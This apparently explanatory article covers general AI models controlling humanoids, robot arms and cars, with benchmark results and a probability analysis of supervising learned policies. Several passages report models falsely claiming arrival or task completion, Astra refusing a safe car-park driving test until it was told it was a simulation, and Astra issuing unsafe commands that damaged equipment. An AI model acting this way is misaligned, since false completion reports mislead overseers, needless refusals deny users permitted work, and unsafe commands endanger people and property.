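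Even so, the best model, Gemini 3.1, sat on the target in only 16.8% of the episodes that required it. It found the target in 64.9% of all episodes and stopped within 20 centimetres of it in 42.4%. The target appeared clearly in Gemini's view in 69.9% of episodes, and the model acknowledged it in nearly all of those, so recognising objects wasn't the main difficulty.

The models often misjudged whether they had arrived. Across all nine, 68% of the episodes in which the model found the target ended without a successful arrival. In 30% of those failures, the model stopped too far away and reported that it had arrived. In 20% it reached the target and kept going, and in 14% it kept walking against an obstacle. Of the episodes in which the humanoid reached a seat, 71% failed at the last step, most often because it sat down where there was no seat.

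Before each movement, a separate verifier reviewed the planner's proposed skill and could replace it, for example if the planner chose to stop before reaching the target. Siyao and colleagues had noticed that the planner's spatial judgement got worse as its history grew, and that it sometimes reported reaching objects that were still far away. The verifier used a short prompt with much less context. In a test of 100 episodes with the model Gemma-4-31B, removing the verifier cut successful arrivals from 27% to 2% and successful sitting from 18.9% to zero, while finding the target fell only from 58% to 51%.

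Increasing the planner's history from 10 past steps to 20, 50 or 100 made little difference, and successful arrivals stayed between 26% and 28%. Without any history, they fell to 11%.

The benchmark is harder in one respect than controlling a real robot, because the models received no measurements of body position or contact. Such measurements seem to help a great deal. In tests by Berman and colleagues, a compass reading improved navigation for every configuration. On ten tasks with a robot arm, a cursor that reported the object and distance at a chosen point in the image raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and object outlines had little effect on those tasks.

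### Claude supervising a robot arm

The planner can also intervene in individual movements. In *hybrid control*, a general model supervises, corrects or instructs a learned policy that produces most of the movement. Berman and colleagues compared hybrid control with direct control on LIBERO, a benchmark of 40 kitchen-style tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. They ran 200 trials for each model and setting.

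Under direct control, the model received camera images and force readings and specified how the gripper should move. Newer models got further than older ones in reaching, touching and grasping objects, but the best of them, Mythos Preview, completed only 5.5% of trials, and several models completed none.

In the hybrid setting, a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the general model could accept, change or replace it. Success rose substantially for every general model, but every combination still did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse here than Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overruled MolmoAct too often.

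The researchers also made three new tasks from familiar scenes. MolmoAct alone couldn't complete any of them. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 each did better, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. This is encouraging, but each model had only 36 trials, and a supervisor couldn't have made the results worse because MolmoAct alone always failed.

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 followed MolmoAct closely on the familiar tasks and much less on the new ones, which suggests they could often recognise when it was failing. The older Opus 4 and 4.1 followed it at about the same rate in both settings. Extra reasoning made no major difference to the Claude models, although it had consistently helped the planners Hu and colleagues tested. This may be because those planners chose whole instructions, while Claude reviewed individual movements.

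### When supervision helps

A short calculation shows why a capable supervisor can make a good policy worse. Suppose the specialist's proposal for a single decision is right with probability $p$. The supervisor overrules a right proposal at rate $a$ and a wrong one at rate $b$, and its correction works with probability $c$.

| Proposal | Supervisor's decision | Probability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
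| Right | Accept | $p(1-a)$ | 1 |
| Right | Overrule | $pa$ | $c$ |
| Wrong | Accept | $(1-p)(1-b)$ | 0 |
| Wrong | Overrule | $(1-p)b$ | $c$ |

The supervised system succeeds with probability

$$p(1-a) + pac + (1-p)bc.$$

The specialist alone succeeds with probability $p$. Subtracting $p$ shows that supervision helps if

$$(1-p)\,b\,c > p\,a\,(1-c).$$

The left side is the probability that the supervisor rescues a failure, and the right side is the probability that it ruins a success. Rearranging gives a condition on how well the supervisor distinguishes right proposals from wrong ones:

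$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{p/(1-p)}{c/(1-c)}.$$

Suppose a VLA is right 86% of the time on familiar tasks, so $p = 0.86$, and let $c = 0.055$, the best success rate that Berman and colleagues found under direct control. To improve on the VLA's success rate, the supervisor must be over 105 times as likely to overrule a wrong proposal as a right one. Even if it catches every mistake, it must overrule fewer than 1 in 100 right proposals. A supervisor that catches half the mistakes and overrules 5% of the right proposals would reduce success from 86% to about 82%.

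These numbers aren't measurements of MolmoAct. The value of $c$ is probably too low, because it comes from attempts at whole tasks, and correcting one movement near the end of a task should be easier. With $c = 0.32$, the rate Mythos Preview reached with the cursor, the required ratio falls from 106 to 13.

The condition fits what happened on LIBERO. On the new tasks, $p$ was about zero, so any successful correction was a gain, but on familiar tasks $p$ was much higher and wrongly overruling MolmoAct hurt performance. If a supervisor overrules right and wrong proposals equally often, as Opus 4 and 4.1 roughly seemed to do, then $a = b$ and the condition reduces to $c > p$, so the supervisor helps only if it is better at the task than the specialist.

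ER 2 can correct a failing grasp without relying on its own motor skill, by stopping the grasp and sending the VLA a clearer instruction for a second attempt. If half of these second attempts succeed and $p$ is still 0.86, ER 2 needs to be only about 6 times as likely to intervene in a failing grasp as in a good one. This is an argument for having planners give instructions instead of editing movements, as long as the first attempt leaves the object where the robot can try again.

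### GPT-6 Astra with and without a learned policy

Direct control has become much stronger on some tasks since those tests. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, September 2026), a report from a robotics company, compared direct and hybrid control on several simulated benchmarks. The hybrid systems used $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence.

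In the JustRUA study's direct-control runs on the RoboDojo benchmark, Astra specified where both grippers should go for the next one to five control steps. In the hybrid system, $\pi_{0.5}$ proposed 50 steps at a time, and Astra either carried out the first 1 to 15 of them or replaced them with a short correction. The team ran ten tasks five times each, starting both systems from the same scenes.

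The hybrid system succeeded in 24 of 50 trials and direct control in 13. But on RoboLab, a single-arm benchmark, direct control succeeded in 49 of 50 trials and the hybrid system in 46.

A test with simulated five-fingered hands gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100. The hybrid system averaged 61.6, $\pi_{0.5}$ alone 44.2 and direct control 16.6. In a fourth benchmark, RoboCasa, a robot moved around a kitchen and performed either one skill or several in sequence.

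| Test | $\pi_{0.5}$ alone | Direct | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | 15.7% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Five-fingered hands (average score) | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |
| RoboCasa, one skill, seen in training | 52% | 28% | 52% |
| RoboCasa, several skills, seen in training | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| RoboCasa, several skills, not seen in training | 4% | 56% | 36% |

The figure for $\pi_{0.5}$ alone on RoboDojo comes from published results, which the team reweighted to match its ten tasks. The team ran the systems in the other rows itself. The RoboCasa rows have 25 trials per system, so differences of a few trials could be due to chance, as could the three-trial difference on RoboLab.

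Astra's 98% on RoboLab can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 5.5% on LIBERO because the tasks and harnesses were different. JustRUA showed that the harness alone can change Astra's scores a great deal. RoboLab's rules also allowed Astra to make repeated attempts, which makes its lead over $\pi_{0.5}$ look larger than it would under equal conditions.

### Why the ranking reverses

For RoboDojo, the learned policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, had been trained on the benchmark's tasks, many of which need two coordinated arms or careful contact. It supplied movements that Astra had trouble producing, while Astra corrected the policy's targets and tracked the state of the task. The hybrid system scored 100 on folding clothes, where direct control scored 40, and 53 on imitating a sorting sequence, where direct control scored zero.

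RoboLab's tasks mostly involved picking up an object and putting it somewhere. Astra could already plan and perform these movements, but $\pi_{0.5}$ hadn't been trained on the tasks. Its proposals were often wrong, so reviewing them gave Astra more chances to accept a mistake. Direct control also did better on a few RoboDojo tasks, such as classifying objects, where it scored 100 and the hybrid system scored 71. But it didn't do better on every sorting or placing task. It scored 36 at putting bottles in a bin, while the hybrid system scored 100.

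The earlier calculation can be extended to compare hybrid control with direct control. If Astra's own actions work with probability $c$, hybrid control does better when

$$p(1-a)(1-c) > (1-p)(1-b)\,c.$$

The left side counts decisions where accepting the policy's proposal avoids a mistake that Astra would have made. The right side counts decisions where Astra accepts a wrong proposal but would have succeeded alone. Rearranged, the condition is

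$$\frac{1-b}{1-a} < \frac{p/(1-p)}{c/(1-c)},$$

so what matters is how often Astra accepts wrong proposals compared with right ones.

With the table's success rates for $p$ and $c$, the right side is 0.01 on RoboLab and 0.03 on the unseen RoboCasa tasks. In both cases the hybrid system could beat direct control only if Astra almost never accepted a bad proposal, and it did worse. The right side is 0.5 on RoboDojo and higher on both sets of familiar RoboCasa tasks, and the hybrid system did better on all three. The fit is rough because the success rates apply to whole tasks, while Astra reviewed many short movements within each task.

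RoboDojo also shows a limitation of the calculation. Even a perfect supervisor, with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, could reach only $p + (1-p)c$, which is 38% for $p = 0.157$ and $c = 0.26$. The hybrid system could reach 48% because it combined the two sources of skill within a single task.

Suppose a task requires finding the right object and then folding it. Astra finds the object 90% of the time and folds it successfully 20% of the time, while the policy finds it 20% of the time and folds it successfully 90% of the time. Either one alone completes the task 18% of the time. If each does the part it is better at, they complete it 81% of the time. The supervisor's most valuable contribution may therefore be deciding which system handles each part.

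One trial of a separate disk-stacking task, for a robot with two arms and two hands, shows this within a few seconds of movement. The policy was about to release a disk that was still above the stack. Astra delayed the release, lowered the disk until it made contact, and then let the policy release it and withdraw the hand. The hybrid system succeeded in 5 of 10 trials.

### What it costs to review every movement

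Galbot Team also found that supervision sometimes caused failures on tasks the policy could complete alone. In RoboCasa, $\pi_{0.5}$ alone set up a coffee mug in three of five trials and washed lettuce in two of five. The hybrid system failed every trial of both tasks. On the simplest RoboCasa tasks, the hybrid system and the policy alone succeeded equally often but in different trials, so Astra's supervision lost as many successes as it added.

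Astra also had trouble judging its own corrections. In one disk-stacking trial, it twice moved the disk away from the destination, and the robot made progress again only when the policy resumed control. In another test, it reported that it had placed an egg upright, but the egg was lying on its side.

The policy produced most of the movement in the hybrid systems, but Astra still had to review it. On RoboDojo, 85.6% of the control steps followed $\pi_{0.5}$, yet the 50 hybrid trials used 625 million tokens, compared with 1.13 billion for direct control. The hybrid system averaged about 12.5 million tokens and 34 seconds of simulated movement per trial, although 97% of the tokens were repeated input that the system had already stored. On RoboCasa, the hybrid system made more requests to Astra than direct control did (8,941 compared with 7,910).

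These tests also did not count Astra's response time on the robot's clock. In a separate walking test, Astra wrote detailed movement targets for a humanoid. Thirty seconds of motion required 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes of waiting, and the humanoid still ended 6.5 metres from its goal. With a specialist planner that took about 0.08 seconds per call, the humanoid reached the goal in 13 seconds of movement.

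A physical robot's surroundings keep changing while a model reviews each proposal. The model could review less often, for example every 4 to 8 seconds as Hu and colleagues recommend, or only when an event monitor detects a problem. But the policy would then act unsupervised for longer, giving the model fewer chances to prevent mistakes such as releasing a disk too early.

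## Driving as one capability among several

On the way to the pharmacy, a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres every second, so its driver has little time to review a decision. The household agent could also buy the skill of driving ready-made, since people in several cities already pay for rides in cars with no human driver. How much of the driving the agent should leave to a ready-made driving system depends partly on how that system works.

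### A chain of modules

A modular driving system divides the work among separate programs. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes five stages:

1. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light).
2. Perception turns the data into objects, lanes and signals.
3. Prediction estimates where other road users will go.
4. Planning chooses a safe path and speed.
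5. Control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking.

A small error at an early stage can grow as it passes down the chain, even when every later stage works correctly on the information it receives. Suppose a cyclist is riding at 5 metres per second alongside the car's lane, and perception gets her direction wrong by 10 degrees. She will ride 15 metres in the next three seconds, and prediction extends the wrong direction over that distance, so it misplaces her by $15 \times \sin 10° \approx 2.6$ metres to the side. If the error points towards the car, the planner brakes hard for a cyclist who is riding straight on. If she is turning into the lane and the error points away from it, the planner may not brake at all.

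A module can also lose information without making an error. Kapse gives the example of object detectors, which typically output only a box around each object and a label. If the cyclist looks over her shoulder and puts out an arm, the detector may still output only a box and the label "cyclist", which gives the planner no sign that she is about to turn.

The advantage of a chain is that people can inspect it. After a bad stop, an engineer can check the cyclist's recorded direction, find the 10-degree error and fix the perception program without rebuilding the planner.

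### Training the whole driver at once

An end-to-end driving system learns to convert sensor data into a path, or into steering and speed, as a single task. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, a 1989 network with 29 hidden units that steered a vehicle using a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarser laser image.

Most such systems start by imitating people. If $o$ is what the sensors record, $a$ is what the human driver did and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, training can adjust the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average error

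$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi_\theta(o) - a \rVert^2.$$

The training software traces this error back through the whole network, so the layers nearest the camera learn to keep whatever information improves the driving. They could learn to keep the position of the cyclist's arm if the data included enough cyclists who signalled. A separately trained detector, by contrast, might receive the same penalty for missing a parked car 80 metres away as for missing a child at the kerb.

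*Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from the research group KE:SAI, releases a driving policy and its training recipe, and addresses two of the problems with learning to drive by imitation. In the copycat problem, a policy learns to repeat its previous action, which is usually right because people drive smoothly, but wrong when a light changes. In target point bias, it steers towards the next point on the route instead of following the road. A policy with either problem can have a low training error and still drive badly. Imitation policies also don't record a cyclist's direction for an engineer to check, so the cause of a mistake is harder to find.

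KE:SAI's driving policy has 68 million parameters, uses only cameras and takes less than a day to train on one machine with eight graphics processors. KE:SAI reports that the policy beat Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the driving simulator AlpaSim, although Nvidia had trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of selected driving. This is the developers' own result and comes from simulation, but it suggests that a competent specialist driving model can be far smaller than a general model.

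### Mixed designs and a partial comparison

Many newer systems train the parts together but keep some outputs that people can read. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) introduced DrivoR, which compresses the images from several cameras into a small set of vectors. One part of the network uses these vectors to propose several paths, and another predicts separate scores for each path's safety, comfort and efficiency. Developers can change how much each score counts without retraining, and can see whether the system took a risky path because the safety score was wrong or because the efficiency score counted too much.

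The designs are hard to compare fairly. Early tests measured the distance between a planned path and the one a human had driven, and KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) explains why that can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the human drove at 10 metres per second for four seconds. A system that stays in the lane at 8 metres per second ends up 8 metres behind, with an average error of 4 metres. One that keeps the human's speed but drifts 3 metres sideways off the road has an average error of only 1.5 metres.

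NAVSIM, a test that KE:SAI researchers helped to create, simulates each planned path for a few seconds and scores its safety, comfort and progress. When its developers introduced it in 2024, they tested a rule-based planner and TransFuser, an end-to-end system. The planner received the true positions of all road users, as if it had a perfect perception module, while TransFuser used cameras and lidar. All scores are out of 100.

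| Driver | Overall | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner, perfect perception | 89.1 | 94.6 | 99.8 |
| TransFuser, end-to-end | 84.0 | 97.7 | 92.8 |
| Human | 94.8 | 100 | 100 |

The planner almost never left the road, because it had an exact map. It collided more often, even with perfect perception, partly because it assumed everyone else would keep their current speed and direction. With a real perception module, it would probably have done worse. The scoring method also favoured it, because NAVSIM's developers adapted that method from the planner's rule for choosing paths.

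Later end-to-end systems have scored above 90 using only sensor data. But some, including DrivoR, learn to predict scores of this kind during training, so their results may partly reflect training for the test. The evidence suggests that driving doesn't need separate modules, but it doesn't show that removing them makes a car safer on real streets.

The companies now describe mostly end-to-end designs, with different additions. In December 2025, Waymo described one large model that combines a fast network for sensor data with a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes. It can be trained as a whole, but it also outputs objects and road layout in readable form, and a separate layer checks the path before the car follows it. Tesla has said that a single network turns camera images into driving commands and can also produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of the surroundings.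 Wayve, a British company, trains its driver end to end and says it doesn't need a detailed map of each city. These accounts come from the companies themselves and don't include controlled comparisons with modular versions.

### Which language models actually drive

Language models can have several roles in a car, and some only assist passengers. In December 2025, a researcher found instructions in Waymo's app for an unreleased assistant that would use Google's Gemini to answer passengers' questions and adjust settings such as the cabin temperature. The instructions told it to keep itself distinct from the driving system, and it couldn't change the route.

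Other models give instructions to a separate driving system. Tesla added navigation commands to its Grok assistant in the same month, so a person can set or change a destination by talking to it. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) discusses Talk2Drive, a 2024 research system that turns spoken requests into settings for existing driving software. If a passenger asks for a gentler ride, the language model might lower a limit on acceleration, but the existing software still steers.

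In a third group, the language model does some or all of the driving. DriveVLM produces driving decisions and a rough path, which a conventional planner refines. Wayve's LINGO-2, a vision-language-action model, goes further and drives on public roads while commenting on what it is doing. Its comments could help an engineer, but they don't prove why the car acted as it did. The model could give a plausible explanation, such as "slowing for the cyclist", for an action that had another cause.

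Ramabadran and colleagues point out that both DriveVLM and LINGO-2 were trained on driving. General knowledge of traffic isn't enough for driving. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (2025) found that general models knew basic traffic rules but often applied them badly in particular scenes. Those models are now old, but it still matters whether a model can apply a rule at a junction as well as know it.

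Some companies also want to use the same technology in cars and robots. Tesla says its approach to driving carries over to its humanoid, Optimus, and the Chinese carmaker XPeng has presented one model that drives cars and robotaxis and moves the limbs of humanoids. Training a shared model on data from both cars and robots could improve both. It wouldn't by itself create the household agent, because the copy in the car has no record of which tablets the robot needs unless other software passes that information on.

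Booking agents are closer to what the errand requires. Amazon's assistant Alexa+ can order an Uber, and in some American cities Uber sends customers a Waymo, so a software agent can already order a self-driving car indirectly. The agent requests the ride and supplies the destination but has no access to the steering.

### Why a closed service is the likelier arrangement

A closed service accepts a request and returns results, but doesn't let the caller change how it does the work. A driving service could accept a pickup point, a destination and a latest arrival time. It could return an estimated arrival time, a refusal or a message that the road is blocked.

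**Reaction time.** The general latency gap matters more in a car because of the distances involved. If a car travels at speed $v$, takes $\tau$ seconds to react and brakes at a rate $b$, it stops after

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, stops in about 15 metres if its driving system reacts in 0.1 seconds. If the system takes 5 seconds, the car needs about 83 metres and covers the first 69 before it starts to brake. Large models also usually run on distant servers. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra is far too large to run on a robot, so robots would probably need a small local model in case the connection fails. A car also needs a local model because it can lose its connection in a tunnel.

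Developers test and approve a driving system for an *operational design domain*, a defined set of conditions such as certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. The results apply only to the system they tested. If an outside agent could alter the steering, the developers would have to test the two together, and perhaps test them again whenever the agent's model changed.

Road tests of rare events take a very long time. If deaths occur independently at a rate $r$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$, a fleet must therefore drive

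$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r}$$

miles without a death. Two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, made this calculation in 2016 using the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The answer is 275 million miles. Simulation and data on lesser crashes can provide evidence sooner, but a household agent that receives a new model every few months couldn't repeat such a test each time.

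**Legal responsibility.** Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, much of which still awaits detailed regulations, makes an authorised company responsible for how a self-driving car behaves. It also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most offences that arise from the driving while the system is in control. These rules are easy to apply if the agent only gave the car an address. But if the agent overrode the steering just before a crash, the driving company, the agent's developer and the resident could each blame another, which gives the driving company a strong reason not to let the agent control the steering.

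### A general model at the wheel

The opposing view is that these boundaries reflect the weakness of earlier general models. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), MIT professor Phillip Isola argues that any robot with an internet connection could become a tool for such models, and that "a car might be as easily controlled as a factory arm." A manufacturer would only have to give the model access to the sensors and controls, so a machine could gain abilities without new hardware or a driving policy of its own. Isola acknowledges that latency and reliability are current limits and that the connection could be vulnerable to hackers, but he suspects the performance limits can be overcome.

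DrivingBench tested the idea on a 2022 Toyota Corolla in a car park. Ramabadran and colleagues gave four general models the same three tools. The first returned camera images, speed and steering, the second set the direction, steering, speed and duration of a movement, and the third braked. The models chose the commands, and the openpilot driver-assistance software carried them out. The car kept following its current command while the model generated the next one, and braked if the current one ran out first. A safety driver was ready to take over.

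The models had to follow a 127-metre route between cones, with one left turn and two right turns, and stop in a marked area. Each had up to three attempts in one conversation, so it could learn from earlier failures. Progress is the share of the route completed.

| Model | First attempt | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | not needed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% |
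| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Astra's success is a change from the earlier systems because nobody had trained it specifically for this car or course. It reached the finish area after 4 minutes and 44 seconds and ended the run after 5 minutes and 22 seconds. Ramabadran and colleagues record 24 commands and 134.7 metres of driving, an average of 1.5 kilometres per hour, well below walking pace. The run cost $7.74, or about $57 per kilometre.

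Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn. The models often misjudged which side of a line of cones they should drive on, or acted on an old image. Grok and Sol diagnosed their mistakes correctly between attempts but still drove much the same way. TecnoAndroid's *GPT-6 Astra guida una Toyota Corolla vera, prima IA generalista* reports that in one attempt Fable moved the car for only 31 of 190 seconds and spent the rest thinking. It also quotes Ramabadran as saying that using a general language model for real driving is "absolutely not practical" today.

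The design of the tools mattered, as it had for the simulated arm in JustRUA. In an early version, the model drew a path and the harness followed it. During one test, the car moved 2.4 metres while the model planned, and the harness rejected a valid turn because the car's steering no longer matched the start of the path. The final version accepted steering as a percentage and showed the model how old each image was. The researchers had no controlled comparison of the two versions. They also ran the models in three different agent applications, with only Astra and Sol sharing one, so the table doesn't isolate the models' driving ability.

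The models also couldn't be relied on to accept the driving task. Astra often refused during development, even in an empty car park, until the researchers changed the prompt and the task description. TecnoAndroid reports that the researchers presented the test as a simulation and renamed the server "DrivingBench Sandbox". Yet in another study, RoboHarm, Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions for a robot arm. A model that may refuse a safe trip because of a server's name is too unreliable to drive a car. Telling it that a real street is a simulation would be a poor remedy, since it might then drive less carefully around people.

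The demonstration supports part of Isola's argument. A general model can operate a car it hasn't driven before, and future models will probably do it faster. This could be useful for machines that have no driving system, such as an old tractor on private land, or for moving a parked car two metres to clear a garage door. But the test included no pedestrians or traffic, and one success on a fixed course of cones provides almost no evidence about the risk of rare accidents. Even a much faster model would need its own testing and a company willing to accept responsibility for it.

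General models can also improve driving without controlling the car in real time. Waymo describes using large models to train smaller ones that run in the vehicle. The car can then use what a general model has learned about unusual scenes and still react quickly.

### The decisions left to the household agent

On the errand, the agent would decide whether anyone needs to drive, since the pharmacy might deliver. It would also choose the branch, the departure time and any other stops. If the branch was outside the car's service area, the agent would have to find another branch or another way to travel.

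The driving system would control the steering, speed, lane and distance to other cars. It could also choose the route within limits the agent set, such as avoiding tolls. An instruction to hurry might change the route or the departure time, but it shouldn't let the agent reduce the gap to the car in front. If someone steps into the road, the driving system should brake without asking the agent.

The agent needs the driving service to report the spread of likely travel times as well as the average. Suppose the pharmacy closes in 30 minutes and the trip takes 20 on average. If travel times follow a normal distribution, the car will arrive before closing about 98% of the time with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, but only about 75% of the time with a standard deviation of 15. The agent can't distinguish these cases from the average alone, and in the second it might do better to phone and ask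 the pharmacist to wait.

A successful trip doesn't by itself finish the errand. If the pharmacy has moved, the car will still report that it arrived at the old address, and the agent must decide where to go next.

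## Replacing specialists with one general model

The household agent can use an existing service for driving, but nobody sells a specialist for every object in a stranger's bathroom. When the robot encounters its first child-resistant cap, it could handle it in three ways. The orchestrator could call a policy already trained on such caps. A general model could do the task in place of that policy, looking at the cap and choosing the movements itself. Or the general model could write a new controller, such as a program that pushes and turns the cap, which the robot would then run without the model.

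| Route | What chooses the movements | When the general model runs | What a new kind of cap requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling specialists | A learned policy | Between steps | A new policy, if the old one fails |
| Absorbing their abilities | The general model | At every movement | Possibly nothing |
| Writing controllers | A program | Beforehand, and again after a failure | A new program |

The routes can be mixed. A model can write a program that calls specialists, and a model that controls an arm directly can also write code to help itself, as Astra did for its geometry in JustRUA.

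### Turning movements into tokens

A language model outputs tokens one at a time from a fixed vocabulary. To take over a policy's work, it needs a way to represent movements as tokens.

DeepMind's Gato, which Scott Reed and colleagues described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was an early attempt to replace specialists with one general model. One network with 1.2 billion parameters learned 604 tasks and could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Its vocabulary had 32,000 tokens for pieces of text. To represent a continuous number, such as a joint's speed, the software compressed it to the range from −1 to 1 and assigned it to one of 1,024 equal intervals, each with its own token. The network could then learn to predict joint movements in the same way as words.

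Gato scored at least half as well as an expert on more than 450 of the tasks. However, most of the experts in the simulated control tasks were specialist AI systems, and Gato learned by imitating recordings of them. Its developers therefore needed specialists to produce the training data, even though Gato ran without them.

Google's RT-2 (2023) started from models that had already learned from images and text on the web. Understanding Robots explains that the researchers trained them further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. RT-2 wrote each command as a short string of whole numbers. Three gave the change in the gripper's position, three its rotation and one its opening, and another indicated whether to stop. Each continuous quantity $x$ became one of 256 intervals:

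$$b = \left\lfloor 256\,\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} \right\rfloor$$

Suppose the gripper can move up to 5 centimetres forward or backward per command, and the correct movement is 1.2 centimetres forward. Then $b = 158$. The model outputs the token for 158, and the harness converts it to the middle of interval 158, which is 1.19 centimetres. The intervals are 0.39 millimetres wide, so rounding adds an error of at most 0.2 millimetres. That is small enough for most household tasks, and the hard part is predicting the correct number.

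Training on the web helped RT-2 recognise things that weren't in its robot data. When someone asked for the extinct animal, it could pick up a toy dinosaur. In Google's tests, it succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. But it could still perform only the kinds of movement in the demonstrations, so a model like this might read "push down and turn" on a cap and be unable to do it.

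RT-2 was also slow. Its largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced one to three commands a second. Later VLAs are mostly smaller and predict a whole series of movements at once. Physical Intelligence's first VLA, $\pi_0$, has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement.

Writing a long series of movements number by number would take many tokens. *VICTR* (Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one-second series with 30 steps and 20 numbers per step, or 600 numbers. Its software describes how each number changes over the second as a sum of slow and fast waves, keeps the slowest 20 of the 30 waves, and compresses the result into tokens with reserved places in the model's vocabulary. The VLA reads demonstrations in this form, but it produces its own movements as continuous numbers, through a part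 of the network trained for that purpose, so tokens aren't the only way to connect a language model to an arm.

Astra can work without a special vocabulary for movements. In the RoboDojo tests below, it wrote target positions as ordinary digits in a tool call, and the researchers gave it no robot training of their own.

### Astra against 40 robot policies

Robocurve, an independent evaluator of robots, tests whether general models can put a block in a bowl. Its co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots that the success rate was 5% with Claude Fable 5 and 95% with Astra. Changing the model made the difference, which is good evidence that a general model can learn this skill, though it is one of the simplest things a gripper can do.

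*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) reports a much broader test, which gave Astra 50 attempts at each of RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks and compared it with 40 public robot policies. Astra had no ready-made actions such as "pick" or "place". As in JustRUA, it chose target positions for the grippers. The table shows the percentage of attempts that fully succeeded for Astra and for DM0.5, the best of the public policies.

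| Kind of task | Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 0.0 |
| Long-horizon | 8.3 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 1.7 |
| Open-ended | 31.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 | 0.9 |

GPT-5.5 almost always failed with the same tools and software that Astra used, so these alone don't explain Astra's success. This result doesn't apply to general models as a group.

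Astra's lead comes from open-ended tasks and tests of generalization. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at a task that involved solving an equation, and none of the public policies succeeded at all. The public policies were better at tasks that required careful contact. The best policies inserted tubes into a rack in 59% of attempts and built a tower in 79%, while Astra never inserted the tubes and built the tower in only 2% of attempts.

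Zhang and colleagues list 15 tasks where either Astra or the best public policy succeeded at least 20% of the time and the other less than 5%. The average success rate on these tasks would be 21.7% with Astra alone, 28.6% with the best public policy for each task, and 49.0% with an orchestrator that always chose the better of the two. These figures exaggerate the benefit because the tasks have the sharpest contrasts and the calculation uses the best of 40 policies, chosen with hindsight. Still, they suggest that a general model could gain a lot from calling specialists even when it beats each of them on average.

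The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because Zhang and colleagues gave the general models a description of each task and its scoring stages but didn't rerun the public policies with that information. The harness may also explain some of Astra's trouble with precision. With the shorter motions in JustRUA, Astra's precision score (including partial credit) was about the same as DM0.5's 24.8 in this comparison, although JustRUA used far fewer episodes.

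Demonstrations didn't help Astra. Over 340 matched attempts, its success rate fell from 22.9% without a demonstration to 17.9% with one in images and 12.9% with one in text. It coped better with some disturbances than others. On eight layouts of a pick-up task it had already solved, Astra succeeded every time when the researchers turned the camera images upside down, but three times when they shifted every movement by 10 centimetres on average.

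Zhang and colleagues stopped testing on physical robots after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe or physically unreasonable commands, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. So even if a general model replaces the learned policy, the robot still needs narrow software to check commands before they reach the motors. The checking software in the simulated tests rejected invalid targets but couldn't guarantee that a movement would avoid collisions.

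### Understanding a task and moving correctly

In a broader study in October, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what Astra understands from what it can do. They ran more than 2,000 trials in simulation and on physical robots. Astra succeeded in 26.9% of attempts on RoboDojo and 76.0% on RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark.

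The RoboDojo result is about four points higher than Zhang and colleagues found with the same model in a different harness, so it doesn't show that Astra had improved. In the newer harness, Astra could call a tool that checked whether the simulator counted the task as complete. A household robot has no such tool, and HumanCLAW showed that general models often misjudge whether they have finished.

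Zhou and colleagues also created LIBERO-GeoMotion, a set of tasks that are easy to understand but hard to carry out. The robot has to align objects exactly, move and turn them at the same time, and anticipate what each movement will do. A similar problem in the errand would be tilting a tall box of tablets to slide it under a low shelf. Astra succeeded in only 11.1% of attempts. Because the instructions were simple, the main difficulty was probably in the movements, which a specialist could supply.

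On physical robots, Astra reliably picked up and put down objects in simple tasks, but its overall success rate was 40%, and it never completed some tasks with tighter constraints. It chose unsafe grasps, planned movements that the arm couldn't make and failed to align objects precisely. But it could use readings from touch sensors to correct its actions, so better sensors might reduce the need for a learned policy, at least on easier tasks.

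### Two small tests on physical robots

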